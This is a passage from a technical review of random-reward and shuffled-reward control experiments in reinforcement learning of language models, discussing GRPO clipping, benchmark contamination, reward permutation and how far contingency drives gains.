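Clay and colleagues attribute the narrow-set results to repeating the few prompts, which they think pushes the policy towards what it already favoured. This helps a model whose favoured reasoning is correct, as they believe Qwen's is, and harms one whose favoured reasoning is incorrect.

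The design cannot establish that repetition lowered entropy, because the number of prompts and their topic changed together. The narrow sets were small and purely mathematical, while the broad ones were a hundred times larger and mostly or entirely about other things. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, one with 10,000 mathematics prompts and one with 100 mixed prompts. The small mixed set should also lower entropy if repetition is the cause, and the large mathematics set should lower it if the topic is.

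The existing evidence is partial, but it suggests that Qwen's gain depends more on the topic of the training problems than on their number. Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards on all of DeepScaleR rather than 100 of its problems, so each problem came up far less often, and the model still gained 21.4 points. The number of problems also made little difference under real rewards. Training on a single problem with its correct answer gave a gain of 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 for the full set.

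Mao and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt can matter even when the prompt contains no problem to solve. They replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a mid-training OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards, in 32 runs that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and 32 that removed it. The checkpoint scored 20.5% before training. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while no run without it scored above 23% on any test. Since such a small change to the prompt affected the outcome, switching from mathematics to general conversation could easily affect it too.

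The topic of the prompts could also explain why OLMo 3 kept its other abilities. GSM8K scores fell with both sets, but MMLU and IFEval scores held up only with the narrow set. Random updates on mathematics prompts might damage mathematics most, whether there are 100 prompts or 10,000.

The size of the fall in GSM8K accuracy is hard to explain by sharpening alone, in which training makes the policy's most likely outputs even more likely. OLMo 3 answered 86% of these problems correctly before training, so sharpening should have preserved most of its correct answers. The training problems may have been harder than GSM8K, in which case training could have reinforced bad reasoning that the model then applied to easier problems, but this explanation requires more assumptions than sharpening alone.

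A more direct test would find the model's most common answer to each prompt before training and check whether that answer's share of responses rises. Clay and colleagues tracked entropy and the model's likelihood of producing responses sampled before training, which are less suited to this. On average, those responses are more likely under the original model than under any other, so their likelihood tends to fall however training changes the model.

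### What a random-reward baseline supports

A gain under random rewards shows that tying rewards to correctness was not needed for that gain. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is an independent chance draw and nothing else in the training uses the verifier, the rewards carry no information about which responses are correct. Replacing the verifier with one that approves only wrong answers would not change the possible training runs or their probabilities. The model must have improved some other way, such as by using abilities it already had or information in the prompts.

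This conclusion requires several runs, because any single run may favour a helpful behaviour by chance. The eight OLMo 2 runs had split results, so relying on one of them could have been misleading.

Random-reward training repeats behaviours, but it also adds noise to the weights, applies clipping and exposes the model to a particular set of prompts, so the gain could have causes other than repetition. To attribute it to repetition, an experimenter would have to vary how often the model trains on a behaviour while keeping the rewards random and the rest of the training the same. None of the comparisons above does this cleanly. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in its solutions more often after random-reward training, but this rise also needs explaining, and calling it a repetition effect would assume that repetition caused it.

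A gain under random rewards also doesn't show that contingency has no effect when the rewards are real, because two different causes can produce the same improvement. Suppose a model solves more problems once it adopts a better style of reasoning. Ground-truth rewards lead it to that style by favouring the responses that use it, and random updates might produce the same change through a different mechanism. Ground-truth rewards may also produce improvements that random ones cannot. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave it at best small and unstable gains.

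On MATH-500, ground-truth rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did. With enough runs, such a difference estimates the effect of replacing a coin toss with a verifier in that particular setup, including the effect of the different responses the two models go on to sample. It does not measure the share of the gain that comes from contingency, especially where random rewards do harm. In the narrow condition, random rewards lowered OLMo 3's GSM8K score by about 54 points. A ground-truth run that taught the model nothing but left its score at 86% would therefore beat the random-reward run by about 54 points. Clay and colleagues tested their prompt sets only with random rewards, so their experiment cannot be used to estimate this difference.

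In the conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend using spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls and testing on several model families. Both recommendations seem right to me, since the same baseline leads to opposite conclusions in different models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, adds that the studies' results are hard to reconcile because they use different prompts, clipping and models.

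Late in OLMo 2's pre-training, ground-truth rewards raised the score by 79.5 points and random rewards raised it by 4.3, with the same starting weights and the same kind of problems. Nearly all of the improvement from ground-truth rewards therefore required rewards that depended on the answers. Repetition may still have caused part of it, since real rewards also make correct responses more frequent in training. A model trained on those same responses without rewards might have improved too.

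## Competing explanations of the changes under random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the gains under random rewards but leaves the question open: clipping, leaked test problems and the strength of the starting model. Two other possible explanations are measurement problems, including luck with random seeds, and properties of the starting model that its score does not capture. More than one explanation may be right, since gains on different models and tests may have different causes.

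### Clipping

GRPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. The ratio starts at 1, and clipping usually sets limits at 0.8 and 1.2. A positive advantage can't push the token's probability up further once the ratio is above 1.2, and a negative advantage can't push it down further once the ratio is below 0.8. Updates that move the ratio back towards 1 are still allowed. The ratio can differ from 1 only if the weights change between sampling and the update. In the main runs by Shao and colleagues, which use eight updates per batch, this happens from the second update onwards.

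The two-answer policy, with A at probability 0.8 and B at 0.2, shows how this can favour a common answer. Suppose earlier updates have by chance raised B's probability above 0.24, which is 1.2 times its old value. Half of the sampled Bs still have a positive advantage and half a negative one, but only the negative ones now affect the update, so the average update lowers B's probability. If chance has instead lowered it below 0.16, only the positive ones affect the update, and the average update raises it.

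These two corrections are unequal. The logit gap has to move by 0.23 for B to reach 0.24 but by 0.27 for B to reach 0.16, so B's random gains reach a limit sooner than its random losses. The correction is also about a third stronger just past the upper limit than just past the lower one, because GRPO multiplies each push by the ratio. On average, clipping therefore holds back B's gains more than its losses, so the updates make A more likely even though the advantages still average zero. A token with a probability above 0.833 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability exceeds 1, but it can still reach the lower one.

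Shao and colleagues propose that this bias amplifies habits from pre-training. Their main example is code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its solution and then predicts the output, since it cannot run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training with random rewards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If training had changed only the share of answers with code, accuracy would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the observed gain. Code may account for more of the gain than this, because the untrained model scored 64.4% when the researchers made it open every answer with a sentence proposing Python.

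Three experiments tested the role of clipping by removing it. The first switched it off in the code, the second enlarged each update to cover the whole batch, and the third shrank the batch to the size of one update. With a single update per batch, as in the last two, the probability ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the batch is still 1, so clipping has no effect. The run with clipping showed more code reasoning and higher accuracy, and none of the three without it reproduced this within 650 steps. Results from further unclipped runs varied with the random seed, and some of those runs improved. Only the first method keeps eight updates per batch, but all three gave the same result, so a side effect of one method is unlikely to explain it.

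Chen and colleagues dispute this on three grounds. In their runs with the same model, training problems and coin-toss rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that, at their settings, the raw training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that upper clipping makes to it. Finally, accuracy often improved in runs without clipping and sometimes fell in runs with it.

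The figure of 17 is less decisive than it looks because it compares average sizes regardless of sign, and under random rewards the raw signal averages zero. Its random contributions partly cancel, so the total effect of a bias one-seventeenth their size would match theirs after about 300 updates if the bias always pointed the same way. The real correction probably doesn't always point the same way, but the ratio alone cannot rule that out.

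Gains that occur without clipping are harder to explain as an effect of clipping. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150. A study of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues gives clearer evidence. Clipping was switched on but never took effect, because no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in 27,500 steps. Yet 5 of the 30 runs with random rewards throughout gained more than 10 points, and one rose from 16.0% to 85.5%.

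Clipping is therefore not necessary for a large gain. It could still explain why Shao and colleagues' clipped runs improved consistently while some of their unclipped runs improved and others got worse, since a small bias would have that effect. Chen and colleagues did not find the same consistency with clipping, so the effect may depend on the set-up. They have stronger evidence that clipping lowers entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Because accuracy could improve in both cases, a narrower policy cannot explain all the gains.

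### Starting accuracy

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which random rewards do less harm to more accurate models. Let a group of G rollouts contain n_c correct and n_i incorrect ones. The coin toss makes two kinds of mistake: it rewards f of the incorrect rollouts and leaves g of the correct ones without a reward. For each correct rollout, take its reward minus the group's mean reward, and add these differences up. The damage is this sum under true rewards minus the same sum under random ones, which simplifies to

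damage = f × n_c/G + g × n_i/G

Its average over all coin tosses is n_c × n_i/G, and its variance is n_c × n_i/(4G).

Suppose the first three rollouts in a group of four are correct. True rewards would be (1, 1, 1, 0), with a mean of 0.75, so the correct rollouts' rewards minus the mean would sum to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the coin instead gives (1, 0, 1, 1), the mean is still 0.75, but the sum for the correct rollouts is 0.25 − 0.75 + 0.25 = −0.25. The damage is therefore 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The formula gives the same value, since f and g are both 1 and 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. The average damage over all coin tosses is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

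In every group, the average damage equals the entire sum under true rewards, because a fair coin gives the correct rollouts a sum of zero on average, however many there are. The damage is small for a very accurate model because true rewards would have contributed little. This theoretical model measures how far random rewards fall short of true ones, without reference to the starting policy. It can explain why an accurate model loses less and fluctuates less, but it cannot explain an improvement because it includes no effect that would raise performance.

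The formula also gives the same average damage for very good and very bad models. In groups of 16, the average is 4 with 8 correct rollouts and 1.75 with either 14 or 2. Chen and colleagues add that when most rollouts are correct, less of the damage comes from groups where rewarded errors outnumber unrewarded correct answers. That share distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it only describes how a loss is divided among groups.

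Their experiments do fit the broader idea that strong models benefit more. The distilled Llama model also improved with clipping on, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. When they trained on harder problems from AIME instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, whereas the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first. *Mirage or Method?* likewise ties such effects to how well a model already fits the task, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

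Starting accuracy does not explain other results well. OLMo 3 started at 86% on GSM8K and still collapsed under random rewards. Among the 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 that Mao and colleagues trained, the three with the largest average gains had started at 13.5%, 11.5% and 26.0%, which were the second-lowest, lowest and highest starting scores of the twelve. All twelve scores are low compared with those of the models that Chen and colleagues used, so starting accuracy may matter more when it is higher.

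### Leaked test problems

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems appeared in a model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Updates from random rewards might therefore help Qwen retrieve memorised answers without improving its ability to solve problems.

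If Qwen's general skill at mathematics caused the gains instead, random rewards should also work on problems that cannot have leaked. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that they gave no steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic. However, those long calculations are also a different kind of task from MATH-500 problems, so the leak may not explain the difference in results. The AIME results partly avoid this problem, since random rewards helped much more on the older questions even though both years' tests have the same form.

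Chen and colleagues reply that contamination cannot explain the gains, because the distilled Llama model improved and the smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, did not improve much. The Qwen result suggests that a leak is not enough to produce the gains. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because both the base model and the teacher it was distilled from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues provide better evidence. They generated their arithmetic problems from templates and still saw an average gain of 26.8 points at one checkpoint. That checkpoint's recent training data included similar word problems, so the model may have known the method, but it could not have memorised all the answers.

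Contamination alone is also an incomplete explanation. It would explain why a small change to the weights could produce right answers, but not why random updates would cause that change. Clipping, chance or some other mechanism would have to explain that. For Qwen on MATH-500, contamination is a good reason to doubt that a higher score means better reasoning.

### Measurement and luck

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many papers compare their trained models with too weak a baseline. If training improves reasoning, they argue, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or a simple reasoning prompt, neither of which requires training. Graphcore's research blog applies a rough correction of 15 points to the MATH-500 results, leaving a gain of about 5 points for random rewards. A low baseline inflates every gain by the same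 amount, so the difference between ground-truth and random rewards stays the same after the correction. However, subtracting 15 points from both gains reduces the random-reward gain from 74% of the ground-truth gain to 45%.

Scoring rules can matter even more. The main scorer that Mao and colleagues used looks for a final number anywhere in the output. OLMo checkpoints often answer a question and then invent another one, so the scorer may take a number from the added text. When the researchers scored only the text before the next question, the last pre-training checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the first mid-training checkpoint's rose from 13.5% to 14.5%. The checkpoint that had looked weaker was much more accurate by this measure. They chose this second scorer before training but have not validated it.

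In the scan of OLMo 2 checkpoints, 15 runs with random rewards ended at 50% or more under the main scorer. Under a stricter scorer, which also required the answer to appear on the line that the prompt asked for, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero. The models were giving correct numbers in the wrong format, so better formatting cannot explain these gains.

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat under two of them, RLOO and REBEL, which are close to the exact policy gradient. GRPO, which adds clipping and divides by the standard deviation, raised accuracy considerably with one random seed and lowered it with another.

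Opposite results from two seeds look more like drift than a consistent bias. However, RLOO can also drift even if its average gradient is zero, so its flat curves need an explanation too. One possible explanation is that its gradients are smaller. With 8 of 16 rollouts rewarded, RLOO's advantages are about ±0.53, while GRPO's are ±1, although an optimiser that rescales each update would undo much of the difference.

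Their other experiment does point to a bias. In a choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, and the plain policy gradient did not. Clipping can cause a drift in this direction. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation cannot have caused it, because random advantages still average zero afterwards.

Luck also affects which results readers see. In Mao and colleagues' scan, 22 of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards gained more than 10 points, but 8 of the 12 checkpoints had at least one such run. A chart of the best run at each checkpoint therefore makes large gains look typical, even though more than three-quarters of the runs did not gain that much. The average change over all 96 runs was +3.7 points. The stopping point also matters, because 35 of these runs reached 50% at some evaluation but only 15 were still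 there at the end.

Choosing the best run can also reintroduce the information about correctness that random rewards removed. Mao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the rewards reveal nothing about correctness during a run. Picking the best of eight runs by checking their answers then adds at most three bits of information, which is still enough to select an 80% run over seven failures.

### The state of the learner

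Chance explains why runs from one checkpoint differ, but not why some checkpoints change a lot and others hardly at all. The most direct evidence on this comes from Mao and colleagues' experiment with stored responses, which gave two OLMo 2 checkpoints the same exposure and the same coin tosses. The update used no clipping and no term tying the model to its original version. The last column below gives the average score for the text before the next question.

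| Source of the responses | Learner | Average gain | Best final score | Runs gaining over 10 points | Score before the next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 0.6 | 9.5% | 0 of 16 | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0% | 3 of 16 | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.9 | 14.0% | 2 of 16 | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0% | 6 of 16 | 14.5% → 39.3% |

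Within each pair, the coin flips rewarded the same errors and left the same correct answers unrewarded for both learners. The damage that Chen and colleagues calculate was therefore identical for both and cannot explain the difference between them. It might still help explain why the source of the responses matters.

Only one of the researchers' six planned tests remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. With pre-training responses, the mid-training learner's score changed by an average of 13.6 points in either direction, and the other learner's by 1.8. With mid-training responses, the average gains differed by 10.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0), but the planned test, which counted how often each learner did better, found no clear difference. The main scorer's results are therefore stronger evidence that the learners changed by different amounts than that one improved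 more reliably. Under the other scorer, both learners changed substantially, in opposite directions.

The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues' runs on random tokens were part of a larger experiment that compared five kinds of prompt under random rewards. All the runs started from the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%.

| Training prompt | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Runs gaining over 10 points | Runs ending at 5% or less |
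|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions from MMLU, with the mathematics instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the mathematics instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The averages suggest that random rewards mostly do harm, even though the best scores suggest that they work with anything resembling a mathematics prompt. Training on real arithmetic problems lowered the average score by more than 6 points and ruined almost half of the runs. With random tokens, the instruction clearly made the score less stable, since half of the runs with it moved up or down by more than 10 points and none of the runs without it did. The evidence that the instruction made improvement more likely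 is not as strong, because four gains in 32 runs with it, compared with none without it, could be chance.

In the runs on random tokens alone, the trained weights moved about as far as in the runs with the instruction, but arithmetic scores barely changed. The number of updates and the size of the weight change therefore cannot predict the effect on behaviour. The prompts determine which responses the model samples, and so which directions the random updates take. The two sets of prompts also used slightly different rules for choosing tokens, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

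Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight runs per condition. With random tokens and the instruction, Qwen rose from about 44% to an average of 50.8%, with a best run of 91.5%. Llama fell from 25.5% to an average of 16.6%, though its best run reached 64.0%. Without the instruction, no run of either model gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues interpret these results in terms of reachability, their name for the performance a model can be expected to reach from its current state with a given kind and amount of training. They support this interpretation with a scan of 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints, in which true rewards become effective during pre-training and random rewards produce large gains only in mid-training. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or more. Checkpoints with the same score can differ in reachability. Two early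 checkpoints, after 462 and 839 billion tokens of pre-training, both scored 3.5%. Random rewards improved neither, but four runs with true rewards raised the earlier one to 5.3% on average and the later one to 31.1%.

Later checkpoints of OLMo 3 also responded more to random rewards, but results on one task show that the best runs can be misleading. The task required the model to combine facts from the prompt to answer questions such as where somebody's teacher lives. The best random-reward run reached about 80% at three of four mid-training checkpoints, but the average run ended below the starting score at all four. At the first checkpoint, the average fell from 55% to 18%. Such a large average fall would be unexpected if training were simply bringing out an existing ability.

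A small experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that a brief period of true rewards can give training a direction that random rewards alone do not, though later random updates can destroy it. They gave the first mid-training checkpoint true rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Five such runs gained 28.0 points on average, while five that began with inverted rewards lost 7.7 and five with random rewards throughout lost 4.0. Two of the runs that began with true rewards had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. Five runs per condition are too few to be sure of this explanation.

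Reachability describes which checkpoints respond but not what in the network makes them respond. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model may only be learning a more reliable way of producing answers it could already find. The case for looking at the learner is still strong, because the stored-response experiment held nearly everything else fixed.

### Repetition among the explanations

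Clipping comes closest to a repetition effect because it favours behaviours that are already common, whatever rewards they receive. But this bias depends on how probable a behaviour is under the policy, not on how often it appears in training. The two usually match when a model trains on its own samples, but they can differ when it trains on stored outputs. If a phrase is frequent in the stored data but rare under the policy, clipping will tend to hold it back, so counting its occurrences would predict the wrong result.

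Mao and colleagues' checkpoint scan contains a more direct repetition effect, though probably a small one. The runs with random rewards included an extra term, with a weight of 0.01, that lowers the probability of every sampled token regardless of its reward. These reductions can cancel out when a model samples from its whole policy, but these runs excluded the least likely tokens, and the researchers note that the reductions may not cancel in that case. The runs with true rewards did not include the term, so the scan's comparison of true and random rewards also compares runs without the term to runs with it.

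Starting accuracy, contamination and the state of the learner are fixed before training begins, so they are not repetition effects, though they influence the effect of a given amount of repetition. Scoring errors are not repetition effects either, but repetition could change a behaviour that raises or lowers the score without reflecting skill, such as whether the model stops after its answer.

The stored-response experiment also counts against the idea that random rewards strengthen whatever a model does most. Before training, 93.5% of the mid-training checkpoint's test answers contained one of the usual markers for a final answer. After training on its own stored responses, only 47.4% did, while accuracy rose. Without clipping, the average update to the weights was zero, and equal steps up and down in the weights tend to lower a probability that starts near 1.

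Chance drift belongs in neither category. In any finite run, the coin tosses will favour some behaviours over others by chance, which gives those behaviours an accidental contingency even though the true contingency is zero. More repetition allows more drift to build up but does not determine its direction. A set of rewards that happens to help one model may not help another. On pre-training responses, the mid-training learner's three best runs ended at 80.0%, 44.0% and 43.5%. With the same responses and coin tosses, the other learner ended those runs at 4.5%, 4.0% and 1.0%.

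## Shuffled labels and permuted rewards

Coin-toss rewards remove contingency, but they also change the number of updates and the size of the advantages. These changes can also make a coin-toss run differ from a run with real rewards. Shuffling the real rewards or labels can preserve more of the original training, depending on what the experimenter shuffles.

### Coin tosses make too many updates

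A GRPO group changes the weights only if its rewards differ. For a group of N rollouts, each correct with probability p, *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of a mixture of successes and failures as

m = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

Suppose a model solves a problem 95% of the time and attempts it in groups of 16. All 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups (0.95^16), and they are almost never all wrong. Ground-truth rewards therefore differ within only 56% of groups, and only those groups produce an update. Rewards assigned by a fair coin flip are identical in about 1 in 33,000 groups, so they produce an update almost every time, 1.8 times as often as ground-truth rewards.

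Groups whose rewards are all identical are common in practice. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports 430 among 902 groups of eight when training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, compared with the roughly seven expected if a fair coin toss had set each reward.

The advantages also differ in size, which according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) depends only on how many rollouts in the group are correct and how many are wrong. With 15 correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer's advantage is 15 times as large as each of the others, while coin tosses that split evenly give all 16 rollouts advantages of the same size. The squared advantages add up to 16 in both cases, so the extra updates under coin tosses also mean more chance drift.

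The mismatch grows as the real-reward run improves. At a success rate of 50%, almost no groups have identical rewards, but at 99%, about 85% of groups do. A weighted coin could match the expected number of updates, but the experimenter would have to set a different weight for each problem and keep adjusting it during training.

### Permuting real rewards

Permuting rewards within a group solves most of this problem. The verifier scores the 16 rollouts as usual, and the experimenter then randomly reassigns those rewards among them. The group's advantages keep the same values but now belong to different rollouts. A group with identical rewards still produces no update. Averaged over all possible permutations, each rollout's advantage is zero, so the average update is also zero.

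A single permutation can still favour correct answers by chance. The rewards (1, 0, 1, 0) have six possible arrangements, including the original and one that gives every answer the opposite reward. In a mixed group of 16, the correlation between the permuted and real rewards is typically about 0.26, positive or negative, and it averages out only over many groups.

Permuting rewards within a group hides which answers are correct but not how many. Problems of medium difficulty still produce the most updates, as in normal training. This makes the permuted run a better match for a real one, but it also means the theorem by Mao and colleagues about random rewards does not apply. If a verifier approved only wrong answers, a group with 15 correct answers and 1 wrong answer would have one reward to assign instead of 15, and the single large advantage would be positive instead of negative.

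The match also weakens over time. If real rewards raise a model's success rate from 50% to 95% while permuted rewards leave it at 50%, the permuted run will keep producing updates from groups that no longer produce them in the real-reward run. Matching the rewards throughout training requires replaying one run's rewards in another, as Schulz does with yoked copies.

Permuting rewards across prompts preserves less of the original training than permuting them within each prompt's group. Suppose a batch contains one problem that the model always solves and one that it never solves, with 16 attempts at each. Neither group produces an update under real rewards or under permutation within the group. If the experimenter mixes all 32 rewards before reassigning them, both groups will almost certainly receive a mixture and produce updates that the original training did not have. Exchanging whole groups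 of rewards between prompts avoids this, but it still breaks the link between a problem's difficulty and its rewards.

The link between prompts and rewards can carry useful information. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) examined a method that compares a model's rewards with those of other models on the same prompt. It measured the correlation between the spread of the other models' rewards and the resulting change in advantage. The average correlation was 0.21 with the real pairing and −0.14 after the other models' rewards were shuffled across prompts. These correlations were calculated on fixed batches, not in a training run on shuffled rewards, but they show that a shuffled control can give a nonzero value.

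*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) shows a related problem in models that predict people's choices. These models receive rewards as input and are not trained on them. Replacing the rewards with another participant's had a different effect from replacing them all with the number 50, even for a simulated participant whose use of rewards the researchers knew exactly. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on how the experimenter removes the information.

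### Shuffled and deliberately wrong labels

Shuffling answer labels breaks the link between a question and its correct answer, but reward still depends on what the model writes. Suppose 40% of the answers in a multiple-choice dataset are C, and A, B and D make up 20% each. After shuffling, answering C gets a reward 40% of the time on any question, and each other answer gets one 20% of the time. The contingency on answering C is the difference between these rates, +0.2, so a model that learns to favour C is responding to reward rather than repetition.

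Shuffled labels also stay the same each time a question returns, so a model can memorise them, unlike a new coin toss for each rollout.

Shuffled labels may produce hardly any updates on open-ended questions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong labels that the model can produce from those it cannot. If a problem about the area of a field has the label "x = −7/3", no rollout is likely to match it, so the group produces no update. SFT, however, trains the model towards the wrong label even if the model would never have produced it.

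Deliberately wrong labels still carry information about correctness. If an experimenter labels a four-option question with one of the three wrong options at random, the correct answer never earns a reward and each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of earning one, so the contingency of reward on answering correctly is −1/3. To make it zero, the experimenter must choose at random from all four options, so that a quarter of the labels are correct by chance. The incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues used carried information in the same way.

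The table compares the controls in GRPO.

| Control | Groups that produce updates | What reward still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rewards | None | Nothing |
| Coin tosses | Almost all | Nothing |
| Real rewards permuted within a group | The same ones as before permutation | How many of the group's answers are correct |
| Real rewards permuted across prompts | Often more than before permutation | How many of the batch's answers are correct |
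| Shuffled labels | Few for open questions, many for multiple choice | The answer itself, with common labels earning more |
| Deliberately wrong labels | Those where some rollouts give the wrong label | The answer itself, with correct answers earning nothing |

Shuffling can also change how often a model trains on each output. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) controls for this when testing whether SFT gains depend on which choice a teacher model made for each prompt. Its basic control randomises the choices but keeps the same prompts, vocabulary, number of examples, order and number of updates. A stricter control also keeps the number of times each word appears, and requires the new choice to differ from the teacher's on exactly half the prompts. Only the stricter control rules out word frequency as an explanation, so it is the better control for repetition.

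### Earlier uses of these controls

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the assigned label for essentially every training image but did no better than chance on new ones. A network can therefore fit a dataset without learning anything that generalises, and a high training score does not show that it has found a real relationship between images and labels. Later in 2017, Arpit and colleagues reported in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks tend to learn simple shared patterns before they memorise exceptions, so real and random labels lead to different learning even when the final training scores match.

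In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang used random labels to test probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, for example to identify parts of speech. A probe's high accuracy might mean that the activations contain this information or that the probe learned the task from its own training labels. Their control task assigned each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Simple and more complex probes were about equally accurate at identifying parts of speech, but the complex ones were much better at the control task and therefore less selective.

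Later work compared probes with other baselines or examined how much information a limited classifier could extract. Mao and colleagues present random-reward training as another answer to Hewitt and Liang's question, since the rewards contain no correct answers for the model to learn.

The closest precedent for random-reward training comes from machine translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Choshen, Fox and colleagues replaced a reward for translation quality with a constant reward of 1, and translations improved almost as much. They suggested that the gains came from the policy concentrating more probability on a few outputs, not from the reward.

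Constant rewards worked as a control there because the algorithm did not subtract the average reward, so every sampled translation still produced an update. In the two-answer policy, a constant reward of 1 causes as much chance drift as advantages of +1 and −1 assigned by coin toss. The same control would not work with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They tested more training settings, including adaptation to a different kind of text, and found evidence that rewards did matter. Results also depended on how widely the model explored and how the researchers scaled the rewards. The original experiment showed that one gain did not need an informative reward, but that result may not extend to settings where the model has more to learn.

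### Weakening contingency by degrees

An experimenter can also shuffle or reverse only some of the rewards, as in a drug trial that compares several doses. A change in behaviour caused by contingency should shrink as contingency weakens, while much of a change caused by repetition should remain even when contingency reaches zero.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the dose with an index J, the probability of reward after a correct answer minus its probability after a wrong one. J equals ΔP when the action is a correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

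The last column of the table, calculated from the formula for m, gives the share of groups that would have identical rewards at the start of training if every problem had a 12.8% chance of success.

| J | Chance of reward if correct | Chance of reward if wrong | Final accuracy | Change (points) | Groups with no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 6% |
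| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 9% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 1% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 | 1% |

From J = 0 upwards, the gain is roughly proportional to contingency. Multiplying the full gain of 8.0 points by J predicts 5.6 points at J = 0.7 and 2.4 at J = 0.3, close to the measured 5.8 and the average of 2.5 across the two settings at J = 0.3. The number of updates does not explain the pattern. Coin tosses produced updates from almost every group but almost no improvement, and at J = 0.3 the setting with far fewer updating groups had the larger gain. The percentages in the last column are rough because problems vary in difficulty, but the two settings differ too much for this to change their order.

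The result at J = −0.1 does not fit a proportional effect, which would have caused a loss of less than 1 point. Rad and colleagues suggest that long, unfinished answers made the problem worse. As the model deteriorated, more of its answers may have exceeded the length limit and automatically scored 0, which would have lowered J further.

Other experiments found that large reductions in contingency had little effect. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for all of a model's answers to a randomly chosen share of questions. This multiplies the contingency on every behaviour by 1 minus twice the share reversed, so reversing 40% leaves a fifth of the original contingency. Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.9% with no rewards reversed and 72.0% with 40% reversed. At 50%, where the average contingency is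 zero, training collapsed.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a similar tolerance in programming. Reversing the rewards of up to 20% of groups changed Qwen3 8B's test scores late in training by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered them by about 2 points. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence intervals include larger drops.

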